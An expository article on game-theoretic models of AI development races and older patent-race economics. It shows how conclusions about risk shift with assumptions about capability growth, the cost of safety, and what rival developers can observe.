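# How the Conclusions of AI Race Models Depend on Assumptions about Capability Growth, the Cost of Safety and What Rivals Can See

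## What a race model assumes

An AI race model is a mathematical description of competition between AI developers who gain by being first to build a powerful system and can go faster by spending less on safety. Researchers use these models to study how much danger competition adds and what would reduce it. The models use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and draw on older economic work about patent races and contests. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first AI race model, in which each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed.

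Results from race models conflict on some basic points, including whether it helps for developers to know more about each other. Much of the conflict comes from assumptions that don't appear in the models' stated conclusions.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down is very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is hard when both sides want it.

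### Players, choices, prize and disaster

The players are companies or states, often only two or three. The models differ in what the players choose. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms decides when to stop developing, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later model by the same economists, lets each firm set its speed at every moment, from a standstill to a maximum, and resume after a pause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), three companies each choose the share of their computing power that goes into making AI models more capable.

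In these models, a company gains from being ahead of its rivals, but the gain takes a different form in each. Gan divides what a company can earn into a stake that every company keeps if there is no disaster and a commercial prize that only one company wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's profit rises continuously with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves, with no finishing line.

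In all three models, a disaster permanently ends every developer's earnings, including those of the careful ones. A developer who speeds up therefore keeps all of the advantage but bears only part of the added danger. The models include only the developers' own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they also cared about society's losses.

### A table for two developers

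Modellers usually predict what the players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. The simplest models need only a table, such as the one below, which the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use in *Against racing to AGI* to represent the view that countries should race to build AI at human level or above. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

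| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium.

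The game changes if a developer who races alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a lead is worth less than the developer hoped or because racing is dangerous even without a competitor. Each developer now does better by holding back if the other holds back (3 against 2.5), but still does better by racing if the other races. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

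Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer a dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. At a payoff of 3, a developer is indifferent if its rival holds back and still prefers to race if its rival races, so racing is never worse and sometimes better. The payoff has to fall below 3 before a developer has a positive reason to match a rival's restraint.

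The order of the payoffs determines which equilibria exist, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the particular numbers. But the sizes matter when a developer is unsure what its rival will do. If the lone racer's payoff is 2.5, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 80% likely to do the same. If A thought the two possibilities were equally likely, it would race, because it would expect 2.25 from racing and 1.5 from holding back. Racing is here the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, a term used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). So two developers who both prefer mutual restraint may still race because neither trusts the other enough.

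Even so, a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma", to the United States and China.

### Hazard, discounting and the odds of winning

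The table has no time in it, and most of the questions about AI races are about time. To add it, modellers need a way to express danger that builds up. They use the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. In Gan's example a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of disaster within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. (It comes out below 12% because disaster can strike only once.)

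Discounting expresses the preference for earlier rewards. The companies in Gan's model discount at 0.25% a month, so $100 a year from now is worth about $97 today. Hazard lowers the value of future money in the same way, and adding a hazard of 1% a month reduces the $100 to about $86. Developers cannot change the discount rate, but their speed changes the hazard for both themselves and their rivals.

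Finally, a race model assumes a rule that turns a lead into a chance of winning. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes such rules as a standard tool in economics, used to study subjects from sports to armed conflict. The most popular version, which *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) credits to Tullock, divides a player's effort by the total effort of all players. Efforts of 3 and 2 give the stronger player a 60% chance of winning. Efforts of 13 and 12 give 52%, so the same absolute lead is a smaller advantage when both players put in more effort.

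Gan uses a different rule, the logit, in which only the gap in arrival dates matters. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by a constant, and in Gan's main case a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A company one year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. The constant measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If it is 1, the winner is random regardless of speed, and if it is very large, the first company to arrive almost always wins.

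A small calculation shows how these pieces produce a race. It uses Gan's discount rate and decisiveness, but has only two developers. Each has a stake of 100, which it keeps if it survives, and the prize is 300. Each chooses between keeping to a schedule and finishing a year early.

- If both keep to the schedule, each has an even chance of the prize and expects 100 + 150 = 250.
- If one finishes early, its chance rises to 71% and it expects 313, or about 323 once the earlier payment counts. It gains unless its haste cuts the chance of survival by more than about 23%, for instance from 90% to below 70%.
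- If both finish early, neither has a lead. The only gain is a year's discounting, which is worth a cut in survival of about 3%.

A developer acting alone would thus accept a risk several times larger than the two would accept together. If its rival has sped up, a developer that keeps to the schedule has only a 29% chance of the prize, so it gains by catching up unless that cuts the chance of survival by more than about 28%. When speeding up cuts the chance of survival by between 23% and 28%, each developer does what the other does, as in the stag hunt. Above 28%, neither speeds up.

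*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game with the same three zones. Two developers who always play safe get 59 each. Against a safe rival, a developer who always plays unsafe gets 121.6 if it escapes disaster, and the safe rival gets 5.4. Two unsafe developers get 68 each if they escape disaster. When the chance of disaster is below 0.515, playing unsafe against a safe rival is worth more than 59 on average, and mutual unsafety is the only equilibrium. When it is above 0.921, playing unsafe against an unsafe rival is worth less than 5.4 on average, and mutual safety is the only equilibrium. Between those values, both are equilibria. Disaster in this game hits only the developer who took the risk, so the three zones do not depend on disaster being shared.

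### Capability, the price of safety and what rivals can see

Three assumptions do much of the work in these models, and modellers have made very different choices about each.

How capability grows determines when the danger comes and how long anyone has to react to it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each developer a fixed level of capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability rises steadily while a firm develops at a constant speed. In Gan's model it accelerates, because better AI speeds up AI research. Gan's model covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and about 3 on the second. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half, so most of it falls in the final three months.

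Race models differ in what a developer must give up for each extra unit of safety. Gan's companies run everything on the same chips, so more computing power for one use means less for another. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety improves at a constant rate whatever the firms do, so they can get more of it only by waiting. *Racing to Ruin* has no safety research, and a firm can reduce the danger only by stopping. These choices limit the questions a model can answer. For example, nobody can use *Racing to Ruin* to find out what would happen if safety research needed fewer resources.

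The third assumption is about what developers can observe. "Transparency" can mean seeing a rival's capability, its actions or its research findings, and a result about one of these is little evidence about the others. Capability means how good a rival's systems are. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm sees this only when the rival releases a model, so a longer delay before release allows a larger secret lead. *Racing to Ruin* is concerned with actions, specifically whether the other firm has stopped and how long that news takes to arrive (the detection lag). Research findings differ from both because a developer can use them. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings at once, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Inspectors who checked how much computing power a company uses for safety would reveal an action without giving rivals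 anything to build on.

### Testing a conclusion

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models. Gan describes the numbers in the main case as an illustrative scenario. It is therefore most useful to ask how a conclusion changes under different assumptions.

A modeller who changes one input to test a race model must also decide whether to refit the inputs that were chosen to match the original case. Gan sets decisiveness so that racing companies put exactly half their computing power into capability research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Suppose the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18. If Gan refits decisiveness to find what would explain the same race, the companies again put half their computing power into research and the risk is again 75%, because the fitting guarantees it. The decisiveness needed to explain that behaviour rises by more than a quarter. If Gan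 keeps decisiveness at its old value to find how the same market would respond to a slower technology, the companies cut research to 33% of their computing power and the risk falls to 66%.

Refitting can also fail. With a 9-month takeoff period, no value of decisiveness makes a share of one half an equilibrium. With decisiveness held at its old value, the companies race at a share of 95%, the highest the model allows, so the failed refit is not evidence that the race has stopped.

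A more demanding test of a conclusion is whether it holds in a model with a different structure. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes only from building the next system (step risk), so a firm that stops is safe from then on if its rival has stopped too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a system that has outrun safety remains dangerous during a pause (state risk). The two models also differ on whether a firm can resume. In both, Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is low relative to the profit from further development, firms race whatever their rivals do, and that restraint becomes possible when risk is high. Finding the same result in two such different models is better evidence for it than finding that it survives any number of small adjustments to one of them.

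A conclusion is robust here if its direction stays the same when assumptions vary over a plausible range. Changes in size are expected and usually matter less, because the sizes depend on inputs that were partly guesses. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with racing and about 6% under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company. When Gan assumes a 25% risk from racing, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, but a regulator would still choose the rule over racing.

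In Gan's main case, slowing down reduces danger because safety researchers use the extra months to learn things that make later systems safer. Without that learning, each extra month only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, so delay increases the risk of catastrophe and even companies acting together would not slow down.

Sizes near a threshold are an exception. In the game with safe and unsafe developers, raising the chance of disaster from 0.50 to 0.53 makes it possible for mutual safety to last, even though this is a small change in an uncertain number.

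## Patent races: results that turned on how research is paid for and what rivals see

Economists' models of patent races are also sensitive to their assumptions. In these models, several firms look for one invention and the first to find it takes the whole prize. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, concluded that each firm does less research when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed how firms pay for their research and concluded that each firm does more research when it has more rivals.

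### Paying up front or paying as you go

In both models a firm's spending, x, buys a success rate, h, which is the hazard rate of discovery rather than of disaster. Its rivals' success rates add up to a, the prize is worth V, and the discount rate is r. The firm is first with probability h/(h + a), and the race lasts 1/(h + a) on average.

Loury's firms pay x once, at the start. Lee and Wilde's firms pay x per unit of time until somebody wins. (They also pay a fixed cost at the start, which is left out here.) A firm's expected payoff is then:

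- if it pays up front, Vh/(r + h + a) − x
- if it pays as it goes, (Vh − x)/(r + h + a)

Suppose that the success rate is the square root of spending, so that a rate of h costs h², and that discounting is small enough to ignore. A firm that pays up front maximises Vh/(h + a) − h². It raises h until a little more speed costs as much as it brings in, which happens when

Va/(h + a)² = 2h.

Because the n firms are identical, a = (n − 1)h, and the condition becomes h² = V(n − 1)/(2n²). Each firm spends h², which is V/8 with two firms, V/9 with three and 3V/32 with four.

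The left side of the condition is the value to a firm of a little extra speed. Without discounting, this value rises with the rivals' combined speed, a, while a is below the firm's own speed, and falls once a is above it. Two equal firms are at the turning point, so after a third firm enters, more competition reduces the value of extra speed for each of them. With a discount rate r, stronger rivals raise that value only for a firm faster than a + r, and no firm is that fast when two or more firms compete at equal speed.

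A firm that pays as it goes maximises (Vh − h²)/(h + a), and the condition simplifies to

V = 2h + h²/a.

When a rises, the last term shrinks, so h has to rise to keep the two sides equal. With two firms, a = h, so V = 3h and each firm's success rate is V/3. With three firms, a = 2h, so V = 5h/2 and each firm's success rate is 2V/5.

The chance of winning the prize follows the same formula in both versions, so the reversal comes entirely from the cost. An extra rival shortens the race, which reduces how much a firm spends at a given speed if it pays as it goes, but not if it has paid up front. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) describes the incentive as the prize minus the value of the firm's place in the race, which it gives up when it succeeds. In the example, that place is worth V/3 with two firms and V/5 with three, so the net gain from success rises from 2V/3 to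 4V/5.

With the prize set to 1, the example gives these figures:

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Paying up front: success rate per firm | 0.354 | 0.333 |
| Paying up front: spending per firm | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Paying up front: average time to discovery | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Paying as you go: success rate per firm | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| Paying as you go: average total spending per firm | 0.167 | 0.133 |
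| Paying as you go: average time to discovery | 1.50 | 0.83 |

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, objects that calling the two results opposites is somewhat misleading, because one is about a lump sum and the other about a rate of spending. A firm's expected total outlay can also fall under Lee and Wilde's assumption. Here it falls from V/6 to 2V/15, because the race shortens by more than the spending rate rises. The two versions therefore give similar results for total spending but not for speed, which is the difference that matters in a race where speed is dangerous.

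Some of Loury's conclusions didn't depend on the payment rule. In both his model and Lee and Wilde's, discovery comes sooner with more firms, firms in a given market invest more than is socially optimal, and too many firms enter.

Most research has both upfront and ongoing costs, so it is hard to say which payment rule is more realistic. Vickers tried a model in which firms buy laboratories at the start and pay researchers until somebody wins. An AI developer's costs divide in roughly the same way between data centres and salaries. Even after some simplification, he could not say whether more rivals would lead a firm to do more or less research.

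The economist Jennifer Reinganum modeled firms that could change their research effort over time. She found that effort rises as the race goes on, and that it rises without limit if the end date is distant enough. Vickers traced this mainly to a less visible assumption: her firms discounted their costs but not the prize, so the prize kept growing relative to the cost of pursuing it. When he discounted both and removed the end date, effort became constant and the solution was the same as Lee and Wilde's.

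### When a tiny lead ends the race

In all of these models the success rate depends only on what a firm is doing now. A firm that has searched for ten years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that started yesterday. Nobody can be ahead, so firms would learn nothing useful by watching each other's progress.

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's success rate rises with the time it has spent on research. Each firm pays a fixed cost per unit of time and cannot return once it has quit. The prize is large enough for one firm to make a profit, but if two firms stayed until the discovery, each would lose money on average. One firm starts slightly before the other, and each can see how experienced the other is.

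The later firm gives up immediately, however small the head start, because it can see that it would spend money only to quit later. If both firms stayed, their experience would grow at the same pace, and the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival that stays in. The leader would not quit after that, so the follower, still expecting a loss, would. Just before that point, the leader would also stay because it would know the follower was about to quit. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, back to the start.

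This argument needs a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium. If the follower could commit to staying in the race whatever happened, the leader would do better to leave, and the follower would win by threat alone. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which allows only threats a firm would want to carry out when the time came.

They call the result preemption. The follower gives up because it can never become the favourite, even though discovery in this model is partly luck and a follower who stayed could have almost an even chance of winning.

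In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) asked what counts as being ahead. Their two firms take turns to pay for progress towards a finishing line, and each sees what the other has done. If only one firm can afford to finish in a single move, the other gives up, because its rival would get a turn to finish before it could. Harris and Vickers work backwards from the finish to find which firm gives up from almost any pair of positions. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

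The winner depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it turns money into progress. Vickers works through a case with very short turns, where progress is the square root of spending and both firms discount equally. In that case, a firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can start up to twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up.

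Vickers also describes a race in which one firm wants only to stop the other from winning, as a monopolist might. If its position is strong enough, this firm can prevent the discovery without doing any research, because the challenger expects to be blocked and does none either. The blocking firm can succeed even if it is further from the finish, less efficient and has less at stake than the challenger.

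### How followers stay in the race

A follower has a reason to continue if it might overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues call such overtaking leapfrogging and give two ways it can happen.

One is delayed information, which means that a firm learns what its rival did in each period only when the period is over. In each period a firm can take no steps, one step or two, and taking two costs more than twice as much as taking one. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10 and two steps cost 30. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away. If they arrive in the same period, the firm with more total progress gets the patent, and a coin toss settles a tie.

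If the leader could see the follower hurry, it would hurry too and win, so the follower would not try. With the delay, the follower would try if the leader always took one step, because it would pay 30 for an even chance of 100. If the leader always took two, the follower would give up and the leader would waste 20. In equilibrium both randomise, with the leader taking a single step 60% of the time and the follower giving up 60% of the time. They arrive together in 24% of races, and the follower gets the patent in half of those, or 12% of all races, although its expected profit from trying is zero.

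In the general version, a follower who is two or more steps behind quits. If the period is half as long and firms can take half-sized steps, a follower stays only when it is within half a step. As the delay shrinks towards zero, any lead is again enough to make the follower quit. Better information about a rival's research thus reduces competition in this model. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) later studied firms whose progress is private.

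The other way a follower can overtake the leader is through uncertain progress. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, the first of which ends in a preliminary discovery that everyone can see. A less experienced firm may get lucky and make that discovery first, and its rival may then quit. Depending on the costs and success rates, the follower leaves at the start, stays until a certain date or keeps going unless the leader finishes the first stage early. It may compete even though the prize is too small to support two firms for the whole race.

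*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) combines uncertain progress with firms that choose how hard to work. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Vickers's thesis gives a numerical example of a similar race for a prize worth V, in which a firm's cost per unit of time is half the square of its success rate. When each firm has one stage left, both choose a success rate of 0.67V. When the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader chooses 0.38V and the follower 0.25V, and the leader wins about 80% of the time. If the follower has three stages left instead, it chooses 0.07V and has about a 6% chance of winning.

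This follower never quits, again because of an assumption about cost. A firm in Vickers's model can cut its spending to almost nothing and still have some chance of success. Grossman and Shapiro add a fixed cost of staying active to a two-stage race. Their follower quits if catching up would be worth less than the lowest average cost of success, which is most likely when the fixed cost is high or the prize is small. They also show that taking the lead can make a firm speed up, because it is closer to the prize, or slow down, because its rival is weaker. In most of their simulations, the leader sped up and the follower slowed down.

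Laboratory evidence gives these predictions limited support. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tests Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. Tied competitors did invest more near the end of the race, but this may only have reflected a general tendency to invest more after making progress. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately behind, and races did not turn into monopolies as the gap widened. People may be harder to discourage than the theory assumes, so it would be risky to count on a laggard in a real race to give up.

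### No shared disaster

None of these models includes a disaster that hits every firm, which Fudenberg and Koh identify as the difference between the older races and their own. The loser of a patent race loses the prize and the money it spent, but its haste cannot later harm the winner. Firms can also go faster only by spending more, not by giving up safety, so the worst competition can do is waste money.

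In a patent race, a firm wants to know how far its rival has got. When the firms also risk a shared disaster, the detection lag matters too. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that if the lag is long enough, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes.

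## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model: safety traded against a fixed capability

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which a team gets ahead by taking fewer precautions, rather than by spending more as in a patent race. If the winner causes a disaster, every team loses. Their most surprising conclusion is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, or even about their own, but their formulas support only part of this conclusion.

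There are n teams. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 that takes full precautions scores 0.5. It loses to a team with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.6, and the chance of disaster is then 60%.

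Each team's capability is an independent random draw between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Since full safety lowers a team's score by one point, μ measures how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. When μ is 10, two teams are on average more than 3 points apart, so giving up safety rarely changes the winner. When μ is 0.1, any team can overtake any other by being slightly less careful.

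A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The 2013 payoffs can represent a disaster that is worse than victory is good, because only the relative positions of the three outcomes matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents this possibility as an advance of its own model. If winning is worth 1, losing safely 0 and disaster −4, then losing safely lies four fifths of the way from disaster to victory, and e is 0.2. A developer that comes to see disaster as worse therefore has a lower e, even if it likes its rivals no better than before.

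### How much safety teams choose

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what teams know.

In the first case, no team knows any capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds. They argue that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. Against that, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so

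s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

In the second case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With two teams, the more capable one wins in equilibrium, so a team with capability c wins with probability c/μ. Suppose that teams choose safety in proportion to capability, s = ac. Their scores are then (1 − a)c, which are closer together than their capabilities, and a cut of ε moves a team past as many rivals as an extra ε/(1 − a) of capability would. The gain is es × ε/((1 − a)μ) and the loss is ε × c/μ. They balance when a = 1/(1 + e). With n teams the same steps give

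s = c/(en − e + 1).

Weaker teams take more risk because they are less likely to win and so have less to lose from winning unsafely. Their risk-taking also brings the teams' scores closer together, which gives every team more to gain from cutting safety.

In the third case, every team knows every capability, and what matters is the lead, Δ, of the most capable team over the second. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as es is no more than Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of

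s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its lead is at least e. At e = 0.5, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.4.

The leader chooses no more safety than this because the second team matches its score and would win if the leader slowed down. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the second team's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. In the example, the second team's safety is 0.2, and at maximum enmity it takes no precautions. When e is below 1, exact ties also allow some worse equilibria, such as safety of 0.3 for the leader and 0.1 for the second team. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race and find a single equilibrium, which approaches the 1 − e equilibrium as the luck shrinks to zero.

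To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. When μ is small, no team reaches full safety and the averages are simple. The winner's capability averages nμ/(n + 1) and the leader's margin averages μ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 minus the safety level at that average. When μ is larger, some winners reach full safety and the formulas change:

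| Teams know | Risk when μ is small | Risk when μ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − μ/(en), for μ below en | 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for μ below en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), for μ below e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

### When knowledge makes the race more dangerous

For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

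| Enmity and μ | No capabilities known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The race is safest in every row, as throughout the model, when teams know no team's capability, not even their own. In the top row, teams without this information all choose a safety level of 0.5. Once each team learns its own capability, a team with the highest possible capability still chooses 0.5, and every other team chooses less.

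The step from private to public knowledge, by contrast, raises the risk in some rows and lowers it in others. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* makes the general claim that danger increases the more teams know, but Armstrong and colleagues point out later in the paper that public knowledge can be safer than private when μ and enmity are both low. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) mentions the same exception.

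The exception extends beyond low enmity. For small μ, the formulas show that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge whenever e is below 1, for any number of teams. With two teams and e = 0.5, it remains safer until μ reaches about 1.67, where the risk is 27% either way. For two teams, the claim that more knowledge always means more danger holds only at maximum enmity, and even there private and public knowledge are equally dangerous until μ passes 1.

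When μ is large, however, public knowledge makes disaster much more likely. With private knowledge, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which can happen only when every other team is weak too, but with public knowledge it takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are highly capable. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 10, the risk of disaster is 0.8% with private knowledge and 4.9% with public knowledge.

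Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about capabilities when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They doubt that anyone could control this much, and they note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. A policymaker would also have to know μ roughly, since for two teams with e = 0.5 the advice reverses between μ = 1.5 and μ = 2.

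### Reducing enmity

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases, but by different amounts. With two teams and μ = 1, reducing e from 1 to 0.1 means that each team cares very little about who wins. The risk then falls from 0.50 to 0 if the teams know neither capability, from 0.67 to 0.10 if they know both, and only from 0.67 to 0.39 if each knows just its own.

So much risk remains because the scores are so close together. A team that took a little more care would lose to slightly weaker rivals, who are less careful in this equilibrium, so even a team that mostly wants the race to end safely has a reason not to slow down. With public knowledge, by contrast, a leader who is just 0.1 ahead can choose full safety.

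Armstrong and colleagues list ways to reduce enmity, such as building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Bova and colleagues study pledges by firms to donate some of their profits if they win. Sharing the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it affects behaviour in the same way as lower enmity. If both firms pledge everything, neither gains by beating the other and both choose full safety. In their main example, with two firms, public knowledge, e = 0.5 and μ = 2, each firm is better off with a full pledge if it values the donated prize at more than about 58% of a prize it could keep. This assumes that the winner keeps its promise. A firm with enormous profits might have the power to break it, which Bova and colleagues see as the largest obstacle to making such pledges credible.

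### Capability growth and the price of safety

In every case the risk falls as μ rises. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ, because it depends mostly on the technology. They do suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

But μ also depends on how much safety lowers a team's score. This and the other results in this part are deduced from the formulas, and Armstrong and colleagues do not state them. Suppose full safety lowers a team's score by k points instead of one, so that the score is c − ks. Dividing every score by k leaves the order of the teams unchanged and gives c/k − s, which is the original model with capabilities between 0 and μ/k. Multiplying the score lost to safety by k is therefore the same as dividing μ by k. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, doubling this loss is equivalent to lowering μ to 1, which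 raises the risk under public knowledge from 0.42 to 0.67. Bova and colleagues similarly interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Research that reduces the score lost to safety is thus one way of raising μ.

When safety requires less capability, teams in this model at first become safer without going faster. With private knowledge and e = 1, each of two teams gives up half its capability for safety, however much capability each unit of safety requires, until it is fully safe. If that requirement halves, the team gives up the same amount of capability and gets twice the safety. Only a fully safe team uses a further reduction to go faster. This could change if precautions affected the chance of success differently.

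The effect of capability growth depends on whether it changes the gaps between teams. If every team gains the same amount, the gaps stay the same and so does the risk. With private knowledge, this holds only if every team knows that the whole range has moved up. If every capability doubles, the gaps double too, which has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with e = 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 0.67 to 0.33 with private knowledge and to 0.42 with public knowledge.

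This result does not show that faster progress is safer, because the calculation doubles capability while holding fixed k, the capability a team gives up for a given level of safety. If k grows in proportion to capability, it doubles too and the risk does not change. In the model, the probability of disaster also depends only on precautions, so a careless team with a powerful system is no more dangerous than an equally careless team with a weak one.

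When developers catch up with each other, this has the opposite effect from proportional growth. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argues that if algorithms and source code were published openly, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, which would make the race closer. In the model, this means a lower μ and more risk. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, which fits the model if shared techniques let developers be safe with less loss of speed. He expects openness about capabilities to have mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

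### Two teams or five

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public or completely unknown. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on μ. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.19 to 0.44 if μ = 2, but lowers it from 0.047 to 0.040 if μ = 4.

More rivals make a team of given capability less careful. At e = 0.5, a team with capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four. But the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, and more capable teams are more careful. At μ = 4, the winner takes some risk in 24% of five-team races and 14% of two-team races. When the winner does take a risk, the average chance of disaster is one in six with five teams and one in three with two, so the five-team race is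 slightly safer overall.

The two lines cross at μ = 3.8, where the risk is about 5% with either two or five teams. So at this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only in a race that is already fairly safe. Under public knowledge, five teams are still much more dangerous at μ = 4, with a risk of 27%, compared with 12% for two teams.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They see little use in splitting teams up, partly because the new teams would remember each other's capabilities. But their formulas do not describe an actual merger. Going from five teams to two removes three random draws, but the remaining teams do not gain the people and computers of the teams removed. Under public knowledge, a merger that widened the leader's margin would reduce the risk by more than the formulas show, and one that brought the second team level with the leader could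 increase the risk.

### What the model leaves out

Each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot pause, change its mind after seeing a rival's precautions or reward a rival for being careful. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, questions about observing and coordinating over time therefore do not arise. Public knowledge in this model covers only capabilities, not whether a rival has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which teams gradually reduce their precautions in response to each other, but they calculate only where it would end.

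Safety also varies continuously in this model, so the leader can always gain a little safety by slowing down a little. Roussel and colleagues instead let two states either race or pause, in a model that also includes luck. They find two further outcomes, a stag hunt and a case where the laggard races while the leader pauses because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway.

The 2013 race involves no luck, so the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. This makes public knowledge look more dangerous than it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version when luck matters enough there. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including equal enmity between all teams and exact knowledge of capabilities. When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in *AI & Society*, they added to the abstract that its lessons for safer development apply if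 the results persist in more realistic models.

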